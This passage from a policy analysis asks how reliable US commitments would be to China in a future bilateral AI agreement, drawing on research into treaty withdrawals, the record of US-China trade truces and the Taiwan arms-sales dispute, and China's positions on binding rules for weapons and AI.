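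Zhao and Qiu write only about Trump and do not argue that American commitments depend on which party is in power. Other Chinese scholars point to longer-term changes in American politics. Pan Yaling's *The Contemporary Transformation of American Political Culture* (2017) argued that American politics had moved since the Cold War from building consensus to extreme confrontation, which made domestic and foreign policy uncertain. Wang Hao (2017), also at Fudan, described two parties that once cooperated as equals and had become equally polarised, and treated Trump as a product of that history. If they are right, the risk of withdrawal returns whenever an election changes the party in the White House, whoever the candidates are.

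An AI agreement signed with Trump's successor in 2029 should be fairly safe if Trump himself is the cause of the withdrawals. If the cause is polarisation, the agreement's best protection would be terms that Democrats and Republicans both supported from the start.

### Leadership and strategic credibility

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University is one of China's best-known theorists of international relations. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), he argues that a leading state's strength depends largely on the quality of its political leaders. At a minimum, they must give it strategic credibility, which is a reputation for keeping its promises, especially to its allies. He argues that other states stop following a leading state that lacks this credibility, however many weapons it has.

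Yan classifies leading states by whether others can trust them and whether they apply the same standards to everyone. A "humane authority" does well on both. What Yan calls a "hegemony" keeps its commitments to allies but applies harsher rules to rivals. Leaders can move a country from one type to another, so a state that has lost its credibility can regain it.

Of the four explanations, this is the most hopeful for the United States, but it is less hopeful for China. A future president might return to what Yan calls hegemony, once again keeping US promises to Europe and Japan while still feeling free to break one to Beijing.

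The allies now have doubts of their own. Feng Zhongping, a Europe specialist who contributed to the 2025 symposium, wrote that many Europeans believe the United States has changed for good and that its policy towards Europe will not go back to what it was, even after Trump. Feng thinks this belief is driving Europe's new spending on its own defence. But Feng also wrote that nobody could yet predict whether American policy would change after Trump's four years.

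### Whether waiting would help

These explanations have conflicting implications for a Chinese negotiator. On Zhao and Qiu's account, and on Yan's, a better president might keep an agreement. Pan and Wang's suggests that a bad president would follow a good one. Jiang blames hegemony and a legal order that cannot restrain it, in which case signing an agreement would not help. For Xie and Jia, the remedy is to keep the agreement's burden on Washington small.

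The withdrawals are hard to blame on Trump alone, because George W. Bush had earlier withdrawn from the ABM Treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol. Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement but restored neither the Iran deal nor the ban on INF missiles, so the change of president reversed only one of these three exits.

Party alternation is a better explanation, but it does not fit every case. The United States announced its exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, in 1983 under Reagan and returned in 2003 under Bush, another Republican. It left again in 2018 under Trump, returned in 2023 under Biden, and will leave once more on 31 December 2026. Only the last three moves match changes of party. This might be because the parties were more polarised by 2018, but five moves in one organisation are too few to tell.

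The Constitution makes it easy for the United States to leave treaties, but it cannot explain the timing of the exits. Someone still has to want to leave, and the INF Treaty lasted 31 years under the same Constitution. Hegemony doesn't explain the timing well either, because the United States was at its most dominant in the 1990s and stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout that decade.

The evidence supports decline as an explanation better than dominance. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected 387 withdrawals by all kinds of countries from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when they were losing power relative to them. They reason that a declining state sees its bargaining position getting worse and so uses drastic tactics while it can. Xie and Jia similarly connect the American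 exits with the growing strength of developing countries.

The same research counts against other parts of the Chinese accounts. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between withdrawal and populist or nationalist governments, although Jiang expects populism to make exits normal for some time. They also found that states were no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers, which is hard to reconcile with Xie and Jia's claim about burdensome rules. These findings are averages over a century and nearly 200 countries, though, and the United States may not follow the average pattern.

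Economists have also modelled why a government might sign an agreement and later abandon it. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, a working paper from the CESifo research network in Munich, attributes both decisions to uncertainty about future domestic policy, which makes cooperation attractive but also creates the risk that a country will break its commitments. If the model is right, a partner cannot avoid unreliable governments simply by choosing ones that seem eager to sign.

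On balance, domestic politics best explains when the US withdrew, if that includes disagreement between Republicans and Democrats and not only Trump's character. Cost and control help explain which agreements are in danger. For an AI agreement, it therefore matters whether both parties still want the limits once they start to cost American companies money.

### How unusual the exits are

The United States also keeps most of its agreements. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations that it belongs to, and only a handful are on Trump's list of 66. They suspect that officials in the State Department and elsewhere resisted in order to protect bodies where the United States has a formal voice.

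Withdrawals from international organisations have stayed at three or four a year worldwide for a century, even as the number of organisations has grown. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. Trump called NATO obsolete and threatened in 2018 to quit it, but the United States stayed after the allies moved faster on their spending promises. About half of the states that do withdraw come back later.

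A Chinese analyst who assumed that the US would carry out every threat to withdraw would therefore usually be wrong. But counting organisations makes the US record look better than it is, because leaving the climate convention matters far more than staying in a dozen technical bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas themselves call the length of the January 2026 list alarming and unprecedented.

### What leaving costs the state that leaves

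If leaving treaties made other governments less willing to sign new ones with the United States, Washington would have a reason to stay in an AI agreement it had come to dislike. Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023), the most detailed study of this, found that members of a treaty ratify 7–8% fewer agreements with a country that has left it, while states outside the treaty ratify as many as before.

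Schmidt expected states to learn mainly from their own experience, so the members who had a promise to them broken would react and outsiders would not. There are two other possible explanations. If an exit damages a country's general reputation, everyone should become warier of it, because withdrawal is public. If the exit is only a symptom of changed interests or a relationship that had already worsened, cooperation should fall before the exit.

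The working-paper version of *Damaged Relations* covers 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2010, with 74,255 ratifications. States withdrew while the other members stayed bound only 572 times, less than once per hundred ratifications. Schmidt studied the 222 cases in which a country was the first to leave a treaty, because one exit can encourage others. He measured a state's cooperation with the leaving country by counting the treaties it ratified each year that the leaving country had already joined.

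The comparison uses a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

In Schmidt's made-up example, members of the abandoned treaty join an average of 1.5 other treaties with the leaving state before the exit and 0.5 after it, a fall of 1. The average for non-members falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. Because both groups join fewer treaties, only the members' extra fall of 0.5 counts as the effect of the exit. In the real data, Schmidt matched members with non-members that had similar trade, power, political systems and past cooperation with the leaving state.

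Members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties relative to non-members over the seven years after an exit. The gap was 5.3% after one year and reached 9.8% after four. Schmidt also reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier and found no significant fall before the real one, which is evidence against exits only reflecting relationships already in trouble.

Exits do reduce later ratifications, but only slightly. The average treaty had about 25 members, who without an exit would together have made about 368 further ratifications over the seven years. After an exit, they made about 29 fewer. A Chinese government that behaved like the average member would still join 92 of every 100 treaties it would otherwise have joined.

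Exits that attracted more public attention did more damage. Exits from security and economic agreements also reduced cooperation on other subjects, while exits from environmental and human rights agreements did not. Schmidt attributes this difference to the direct harm that leaving a security or trade agreement does to the remaining members. However, only nine of the 222 cases came from security treaties, so the combined result for security and economic agreements depends heavily on the economic ones.

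Schmidt added a case study of France, which in 1966 left the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. The other members knew of the French plans in advance but were still angry and tried to punish France. The case is relevant to the American argument that nobody should have expected the Iran deal to outlast Obama, because a warning may not make partners more forgiving of an exit.

None of the three American exits fits the data neatly. The figures stop in 2010 and leave out two-party treaties and political commitments, so they provide little direct evidence about the INF Treaty or the Iran deal. But Schmidt's idea that experience matters more than reputation matches the Chinese record. Chinese officials complained mainly about missiles in the case of the INF Treaty, which China was outside, while Fu Cong spoke openly of damaged American credibility over the Iran deal, in which China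 took part. Countries outside the Iran deal also reacted to the US exit much more mildly than the participants did. Australia's prime minister, for example, said he regretted it but noted that Trump had long promised it.

If Schmidt is right, Chinese officials should give more weight to promises Washington made to China than to anything it did to Moscow or Tehran.

Other findings are consistent with this. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that investors and risk analysts think worse of countries that leave international organisations, and that other states are less likely to sign treaties with them. Countries that leave are also less likely to win an elected seat on the UN Security Council, though this doesn't affect the United States, which has a permanent seat. The material costs were limited on average. *Treaty withdrawal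 and the development of international law* (Schmidt, 2024) argues that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty but makes negotiations on other subjects harder. Members of the Paris Agreement did adopt detailed rules after Trump announced the first US exit.

A loss this small will not keep a president in an agreement he wants to leave. It is also spread over years, so much of it falls on his successors.

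### China's own promises

Americans also accuse China of breaking promises. *China's Credibility Problem*, an August 2019 commentary in Defense One, describes a series of violations that had convinced many policymakers in Washington that negotiating with Beijing was naive.

One concerns the South China Sea, where China has built artificial islands. At the White House with Obama in September 2015, Xi said that China did not "intend to pursue militarization" of the islands. China later put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on them. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that Chinese claims in the area violated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified twenty years earlier. China refused to accept the ruling.

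In the same speech, Xi promised that China would not carry out or knowingly support the online theft of intellectual property. Within months, private security firms reported that hackers backed by the Chinese government were breaking that promise, and senior US intelligence officials later agreed.

Beijing agreed with Britain to keep the rule of law and a partly elected government in Hong Kong for 50 years after the 1997 handover. Critics say it made this promise meaningless well before the halfway point, citing its handling of the 2014 and 2019 protests. The Obama and Trump administrations both said China had failed to meet important commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization, including those on subsidies and state-owned companies.

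Beijing disputes each charge. It says that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, that its island facilities are defensive, and that American naval patrols are militarising the sea. Chinese officials often point out that the United States has never ratified the Law of the Sea convention. On Hong Kong, foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang said in 2017 that the declaration signed with Britain was a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. China's 2018 white paper on the WTO maintained that the country had kept its accession promises, and cited its tariff cuts as evidence.

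The argument about tariffs is fair, but it does not answer the complaint about subsidies. Of these replies, Lu's statement about Hong Kong does China the most harm, because China is claiming the right to declare a registered treaty obsolete while its 50-year term is still running. That is a freer right of exit than the United States had under the INF Treaty, which required six months' notice.

Chinese officials also answer by listing the American exits, especially from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, both of which China stayed in. Defense One anticipates this reply and says it does nothing to repair China's own credibility. That is true, but Americans mostly accuse China of staying in agreements and breaking them, while the Chinese mostly accuse the United States of leaving. Each government therefore worries about conduct that the other considers less serious. In an AI agreement, American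 negotiators would probably care most about verification, and Chinese negotiators about what happens if Washington leaves.

### The treaty that Beijing wanted ended

China once asked the United States to leave a treaty. In the 1970s Beijing set three conditions for normal diplomatic relations: Washington had to break off relations with the government in Taipei, withdraw its troops from Taiwan and end the 1954 defence treaty. Carter accepted, and in December 1978 announced that the treaty would end. He gave Taipei the required year's notice, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1979.

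Carter's termination of the US defence treaty with Taiwan resembles the exits that Chinese scholars now criticise. The Senate had consented to the treaty under an earlier president, Carter ended it without going back to the Senate, and Taiwan had not broken it. Taiwan's security depended on the treaty far more than China's ever did on the INF Treaty. If Barry Goldwater had won his lawsuit against Carter over the termination, Beijing might have waited much longer for normal relations with Washington.

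China answers that the treaty was never valid. Beijing holds that Taiwan is part of China and that the authorities in Taipei had no right to sign for it, and Zhou Enlai, then premier, denounced the treaty as illegal in 1954. On that view, Carter corrected a wrong by ending it and broke no valid promise. But when the United States signed, it and many other countries recognised Taipei as the government of China. If a state may ignore any treaty it considers illegitimate, it can get out of many commitments, and Washington could make much the same argument about a deal that Obama never sent to the Senate.

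Under Jiang's distinction between lawful and legitimate exits, the 1979 exit could count as legitimate, since one could argue that better relations between Washington and Beijing served peace. But an American president could then make the same kind of argument about China's missiles. Beijing wanted Carter to be able to end a treaty alone, and that same power now makes an American signature on an AI agreement worth less to China.

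## Promises made directly to China on trade, technology and Taiwan

US governments have made promises on trade and Taiwan to Beijing alone. By Schmidt's reasoning, these should matter more to Chinese leaders than the agreements that Washington left.

The Chinese government set out its trade complaints in white papers published in September 2018, June 2019 and April 2025. In the 2018 paper, it said that a country should uphold its agreements "regardless of government succession" and listed the US exits from UNESCO, the UN Human Rights Council, the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade pact and the Paris Agreement. It also accused Washington of having "repeatedly backtracked" in trade talks with China.

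The complaint that one president had undone another's deal came mainly from scholars and commentators in the Iran case, so the 2018 paper gives it much more authority. But the complaint doesn't fit the trade grievances that follow it, because by Beijing's account Trump's government broke its word within ten days in 2018, with no election in between.

### Three reversals before the Phase One deal

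*China's Position on the China-US Economic and Trade Consultations* (2019), published by China's State Council Information Office, lists three American "backtrackings". The first, it says, came after the two sides had reached a preliminary consensus in early 2018 on Chinese purchases of farm goods and energy. On 22 March the United States published a critical investigation of Chinese trade practices, and it then announced a 25% tariff on $50 billion of Chinese exports. The second came in May, when the two governments issued a joint statement on the 19th and the United States said it would suspend the tariff plan, but revived it on the 29th. The third followed an agreement between Trump and Xi in Buenos Aires that December to halt new tariffs for 90 days while negotiators worked on a deal. In May 2019 the United States raised the tariff on another $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10% to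 25%.

The US account begins earlier. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements, and the Treasury said the US imposed the 2018 tariffs in response to years of forced technology transfer and cyber theft, which a seven-month investigation had documented. In 2019, according to USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative and the U.S. Department of Treasury respond* (2019), the two sides had agreed on several important matters before "the Chinese moved away from previously agreed-upon provisions". The US also wanted enforceable terms because of China's "history of making commitments that it fails to keep".

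China's commerce ministry called this "mudslinging" and said negotiators commonly propose changes to a text (TTNews, 2019). Zhang Yansheng, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told China Daily that nobody could criticise China for proposing adjustments to an agreement it had not signed.

That is a reasonable defence, but it weakens Beijing's case. If China could reopen an unsigned text in 2019, the preliminary consensus of early 2018 did not bind Washington either. The United States also kept to the Buenos Aires truce longer than it promised, waiting more than five months before it raised tariffs.

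Beijing has a better case over May 2018, when Washington reversed a public announcement within days. But the joint statement, as the 2018 white paper reproduces it, covers Chinese purchases, investment and intellectual property and does not mention tariffs.

### The Phase One deal

The Trump administration and China signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020. China promised to protect intellectual property better, stop pressing foreign companies to hand over their technology, and open its markets further to American food and financial firms. It also promised to increase its purchases of American goods and services over two years by at least $200 billion above 2017 levels. Washington halved one set of tariffs and shelved another, but kept most of the rest.

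China met 57% of the purchase target, buying $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it had promised, according to Chad Bown, a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics (Bown (2022), *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*). It would have bought more by repeating its 2017 purchases for two years. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) puts the promise at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, or about two fifths. USTR also accused China of failing to keep its other commitments, including those on intellectual property and technology transfer.

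Beijing gave its explanation on 9 April 2025, at the height of a new tariff war, in *China's Position on Some Issues Concerning China-US Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), also from China's State Council Information Office. It blamed the pandemic and American suppliers for the shortfall in its purchases. Boeing built only about 40% as many aircraft in 2020 as in 2019, some American wheat failed Chinese safety standards, and congestion at US ports held up cargo. The government stressed that Chinese imports from the United States had grown by 10.1% in 2020 and 31.9% in 2021. But that growth started from a level depressed by the trade war, and China had promised to buy a specific total.

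Bown agrees with part of this defence. The pandemic cut tourism and business travel by 90%, and the US energy industry had warned the Trump administration in January 2020 that it lacked the capacity to supply what China was supposed to buy. He thought signing such unrealistic targets showed "some degree of bad faith on both sides". However, China was behind on its purchases from the start, and weak Chinese demand cannot explain why it bought so few American goods, because its total goods imports held steady in 2020 and rose by 31% in 2021.

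The 2025 white paper also accuses the United States of breaking the agreement, but some of its charges are much stronger than others. The agreement barred each side from pressuring the other's companies to transfer technology as part of an acquisition. Beijing could plausibly cite that clause against the US law meant to force the sale of the video app TikTok. A complaint about pesticides is weaker because it rests on a sentence in which the two sides state only that they "intend" to hold consultations.

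Of the Chinese government's complaints, the one about export controls has the most bearing on AI. In making it, the government cited only the "principles" of the agreement, not a specific clause. It blamed the American chip controls of October 2022 for a 23% fall in China's semiconductor imports from the United States that year, but controls that began in October can hardly explain most of a full-year fall.

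The chip controls and the TikTok law both date from Biden's presidency. American climate policy has changed with the party in power, but both parties have tightened technology restrictions on China. Chinese officials may resent the restrictions, but a consistent policy is easier to plan for.

Phase One was binding and enforceable, but neither government used its procedures. China missed its targets without formally asking for relief. Beijing said it would have been justified in leaving the agreement by written notice and could have asked for talks under a clause on unforeseen events, but that, out of goodwill, it had done neither. The United States never opened a formal dispute. Instead, on 24 October 2025, less than a week before a Trump–Xi summit, it opened an investigation under its own trade law. The law firm Baker Botts (2025) noted that the announcement did not mention the agreement's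 dispute chapter.

### From Geneva to Busan

By April 2025 Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China had raised its own to 125%. In May, after talks in Geneva, the two governments cut these to 30% and 10%, as DW reported. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side suspended 24 percentage points of its main tariff for 90 days, kept 10 points and cancelled its later increases. The United States kept a separate 20% tariff it had imposed over Chinese chemicals used to make the opioid fentanyl.

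China made one promise that the United States did not, which was to "suspend or remove" the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April. These included restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that the technology, car, aerospace and defence industries need.

Less than three weeks later, each side accused the other of breaking the truce. On 30 May Trump wrote that China had "totally violated" it. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said China was "slow rolling" its compliance, especially on rare earths, according to Fortune (2025). China's commerce ministry answered on 2 June that China had kept its side of the truce and that the United States had "seriously" violated it (Bodeen, 2025, *China slams U.S. for 'exacerbating the uncertainty'*). The ministry cited three new US measures: guidance on export controls for AI chips, including a warning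 about chips made by the Chinese company Huawei; a halt to sales of chip design software to China; and a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.

On the text alone, Washington had the better argument. The US commitments covered tariffs but not chips, software or visas, while China had explicitly promised to deal with its non-tariff measures. Beijing relied on a broader view that a government that agrees to a truce should not take other hostile measures. The ministry said the US measures also violated a consensus that Xi and Trump had reached by telephone on 17 January, three days before Trump took office, according to Xinhua's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025).

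That expectation is understandable, but a negotiator who wants to rely on it should have it written into the text. If an AI agreement did not mention export controls, Beijing might treat the next American chip rule as a breach, while Washington would see the rule as unrelated to the agreement.

Despite the quarrel, the two sides renewed the truce in August for another 90 days, under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025).

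Then, on 29 September, Washington announced a much wider export rule. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The new rule extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on the list, so a Chinese firm on the list could no longer avoid them by buying through a subsidiary. The Chinese business outlet Caixin (2025) counted about 20,000 Chinese firms covered by the rule.

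Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced broad new controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur later that month, and on 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and confirmed matching suspensions.

| | Length of truce | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | 90 days | Suspends 24 points of tariff and cancels later increases | Does the same, and promises to suspend or remove non-tariff measures |
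| Stockholm, August 2025 | 90 more days | Keeps the 24 points suspended | Keeps the 24 points suspended |
| Kuala Lumpur and Busan, October 2025 | One year | Suspends the 24 points, the subsidiary rule and new port measures; halves the fentanyl tariff | Suspends the October mineral controls and matching countermeasures |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two more months | Extends the arrangement | Extends the arrangement |

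The two governments described the Busan terms differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, while China's commerce ministry said it would suspend them for a year. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary of the White House document, its detailed terms also mention a suspension of the October controls and general licences for exports to American users. So even under the American text, China kept its licensing system and could tighten it again.

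Both sides also left open what would happen after the year ended. When Washington formally paused the subsidiary rule from 10 November, the Chinese ministry called this an important step and said the two countries would discuss later arrangements, according to Xinhua's *Export control* (2025).

### The truce in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to set up a trade council, which the Americans call a Board of Trade. Relations were relatively calm afterwards, but in July vice-premier He Lifeng complained to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, about new American trade curbs.

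*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that negotiators discussed extending the Kuala Lumpur terms at an eighth round of trade talks in September, which also included a first dialogue on AI. Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi moved the deadline from November 2026 to January 2027. They also promised to keep working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods on each side, mostly products that raise no security concerns, such as farm goods and holiday decorations.

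Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House was still working to get rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels" almost a year after it had announced that China would in effect eliminate its controls on them. American officials could reasonably conclude that China had kept some control over the supply throughout.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States also announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips from companies such as Nvidia, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by the news aggregator BigGo Finance. Beijing had called a similar measure a serious violation in June 2025, but at the meeting Xi said that relations had "remained generally stable and are improving", and the two leaders agreed to maintain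 the truce.

Xi's warm words could have several explanations. Chinese leaders may have stopped expecting a tariff truce to restrain chip controls, wanted a smooth summit in China, or cared less about American chips as China made more of its own.

### Short terms and quick reversals

Since Phase One, the United States and China have mostly agreed to suspend measures against each other temporarily. A suspended measure stays on the books and takes effect again unless the two sides renew the suspension, so the truce can end without either side giving notice of withdrawal. Either side can also restore its own measures early by announcing it.

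The trade truce limits what either side can lose. If Washington reinstates the subsidiary rule, Beijing can again restrict minerals that American manufacturers would need within weeks. Iran had no similarly quick way to penalize Washington for restoring sanctions.

The truce didn't prevent the escalation of autumn 2025, which began during the Stockholm extension. But the matching threats helped end it quickly, and the two governments agreed to suspend the subsidiary rule a month after it was issued. Still, companies cannot plan an investment around a two-month extension, and every deadline gives both governments a reason to add new measures they can trade away.

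The arrangement may be partly China's response to American unreliability, but other factors could also explain it. China accepted large one-way purchase commitments in 2020, and by 2025 it was insisting on something in return for each concession. By then its bargaining position had improved, because it had found that rare earth controls worked. Washington, too, had reasons to prefer short terms after China failed to meet the Phase One targets. China still makes some promises that outlast the truce. According to the White House, it agreed to buy American soybeans through 2028 and at least 10 million tonnes of coal in 2027 and 2028. But China can stop buying if the truce fails, so these promises reduce its protection only slightly.

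### Taiwan

The oldest dispute about an American promise to China concerns arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said that it did not seek a long-term policy of selling arms to Taiwan, that its sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. It has kept selling arms to Taiwan for more than four decades since, including far more capable weapons than it sold then. Beijing regards these sales as a clear breach of the communiqué.

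Washington reads the communiqué together with China's statement, in the same document, that its fundamental policy was to seek a peaceful resolution of the Taiwan question. Reagan wrote in a private memorandum at the time that any reduction in arms sales depended absolutely on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. On this view, China's military build-up opposite Taiwan justifies continued sales. American officials also cite the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for the sale of defensive arms, and the "Six Assurances" that Reagan gave Taipei in 1982, one of which was that Washington had not agreed to a date for ending the sales. The United States treats the communiqué as a statement of policy, not a binding agreement.

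Beijing answers that neither an American law nor private assurances to Taipei can change what the United States told China. Beijing has a point about Reagan's memorandum, which China never accepted. But the 1982 communiqué includes China's own statement about peaceful resolution, and Beijing cannot expect Washington to ignore that statement while Chinese forces rehearse a blockade of the island.

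On arms sales, Beijing relies on the exact words and Washington on the context. Their positions were reversed over the Geneva truce.

Some Chinese writers treat Taiwan, trade and the treaty exits as a single failure of credibility. Fan Gaoyue, a former specialist at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, made that argument in *Does the US Still Have Credibility?* (Fan 2018), three weeks after Trump left the Iran deal. He wrote that Trump had violated the three joint communiqués on which US–China relations rest. His examples included Trump's phone call with Taiwan's leader, Tsai Ing-wen, and a law permitting visits by senior officials. He called capriciousness about treaties "an old US tradition" but thought earlier governments had seldom left agreements they had signed. Taiwan was the only issue on which he threatened retaliation, warning that China would "counterattack fiercely"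 if Trump crossed its red line.

In July 2024, China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation in retaliation for American arms sales to Taiwan. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the repeated sales had destroyed the political atmosphere for the talks. The US State Department regretted the decision and accused China of following Russia, which had also refused to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. Beijing was making progress on nuclear risks depend on American conduct elsewhere, which Washington wanted to keep separate.

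China's conduct suggests that it takes US promises made directly to it more seriously than US withdrawals from broader agreements or agreements with other countries. It responded to the US withdrawals from the INF Treaty and the Paris Agreement mostly with statements, but in the disputes over trade, technology and Taiwan it imposed tariffs, restricted mineral exports and suspended talks. The comparison is imperfect because tariffs and chip controls hurt China whether or not they break a promise, and Beijing would probably have retaliated anyway. China also gave up little by suspending the arms control talks, since it did not want limits on its nuclear forces. The mineral controls are stronger evidence because they reduced Chinese exporters' sales and gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

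## Whether China asks for legally binding AI rules

Although China distrusts American promises, its own texts on civilian AI, which includes the most powerful commercial systems, call for shared principles and standards that are not legally binding. China has proposed binding treaties for decades, but they concerned weapons, and it made the main proposals before Trump took office.

### Nuclear first use and weapons in space

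Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In January 1994 it gave the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft treaty under which all five would make that promise to one another. The United States has never agreed, mainly because it wants to be able to use nuclear weapons first in defence of its allies. The treaty would have required the United States to give up an option it valued and that China had already given up.

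China has since become more flexible about the form. In February 2024 Sun Xiaobo, Fu Cong's successor as head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, proposed that the nuclear powers either conclude such a treaty or make a political statement. So after the American withdrawals, Beijing was willing to accept a promise that was not legally binding.

China's proposals on space weapons also predate Trump. Beijing set out elements of a treaty in June 2001, and in 2008 China and Russia introduced a full draft at the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. The draft would ban placing weapons in space and using force against objects there. In 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 123 to 52, with 5 abstentions, to urge that work begin soon on an updated version, according to the United Nations.

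American officials object that the draft has no verification system and would let states keep building ground-launched missiles that can destroy satellites. China used such a missile to destroy one of its own satellites in January 2007, a year before it introduced the draft.

The ABM Treaty had banned space-based defences against long-range missiles, so the US exit in 2002 gave Beijing a stronger reason to want a new ban. But China had already asked for a space treaty six months before George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal. Chinese leaders are also unlikely to have concluded from the exit that American treaties were worthless, since they still asked Washington for another.

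The 2008 draft's withdrawal clause is more revealing, because it would have let a party leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States had already left the ABM Treaty under an almost identical clause, and it later left the INF Treaty under a similar one. If Beijing had wanted to make it legally harder for the United States to leave, it could have proposed a stricter clause.

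### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its protocols bans or restricts one kind of weapon.

In December 2016, a month before Trump took office, China told a CCW conference that it supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons. Its model was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently and leaves other military lasers legal. In April 2018 China explained that it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons and not their development. It described these weapons by five features:

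- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point while they carry out their task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop in ways that humans did not expect.

Few armies would want a weapon with all five features. If the ban covers only weapons that have all five, China could accept it and still build drones that choose their own targets, as long as an operator could call them back.

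China restated its conditions to the UN secretary-general in 2024. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) summarises them. China wanted states to sort lethal autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. They would prohibit the first group, on the model of the blinding laser protocol, and conclude a legal instrument on the second. China warned that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence. It also wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, keep to consensus and cover only lethal systems.

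China's votes at the UN are harder to interpret. The General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in November 2023. The resolution asked the secretary-general to report on states' views but did not call for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). It passed by 164 votes to 5, and China was one of eight states that abstained, according to the United Nations.

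Later resolutions were more ambitious. In 2024 the committee arranged two days of consultations in New York, and in 2025 it urged CCW members to finish a set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. China, which had declined to support a request for a report in 2023, did not oppose the 2026 call for negotiations.

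The United States moved in the opposite direction, voting for the 2023 resolution under Biden and against the 2026 one under Trump. The later resolution was much more demanding, so the change of president may not fully explain the different vote. Still, a Chinese diplomat could reasonably see this as another case of the US changing its position after an election.

### Summits on military AI

Since 2023, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have hosted summits outside the UN on the responsible military use of AI. China and the United States both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. The newsletter article *China US and other nations want limits on military AI* reports that critics called that agreement toothless, and that China urged governments to develop ethical guidelines for military AI.

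China then stopped signing the summit documents. It attended the Seoul summit in September 2024 but did not endorse the "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries supported. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present supported a declaration that China and the United States both declined to join.

All three texts were non-binding. If China had refused the later two because they were too weak, it would probably have proposed a stronger alternative, but it did not propose a treaty on military AI in general. It may have disliked the subject or preferred to discuss it at the UN. A preference for the UN does not by itself explain why China signed in The Hague, since that summit was also outside the UN.

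### Civilian AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road forum in Beijing in October 2023. It says AI should remain under human control, states should respect one another's sovereignty, and governments should test systems according to their risk. It supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN. It also opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American chip controls. The initiative creates no obligations for the United States or any other country, even on supply chains.

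The 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan has the same legal status. China released it in Shanghai that July, three days after Trump published an American plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan's thirteen points cover subjects such as shared infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and help for developing countries. China supported a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, and on the day it released the plan, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan sets no binding limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

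China has also signed non-binding texts written by others. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. If the United States will not accept even a general statement, China has little prospect of getting it to sign a treaty.

### What best explains the choice of form

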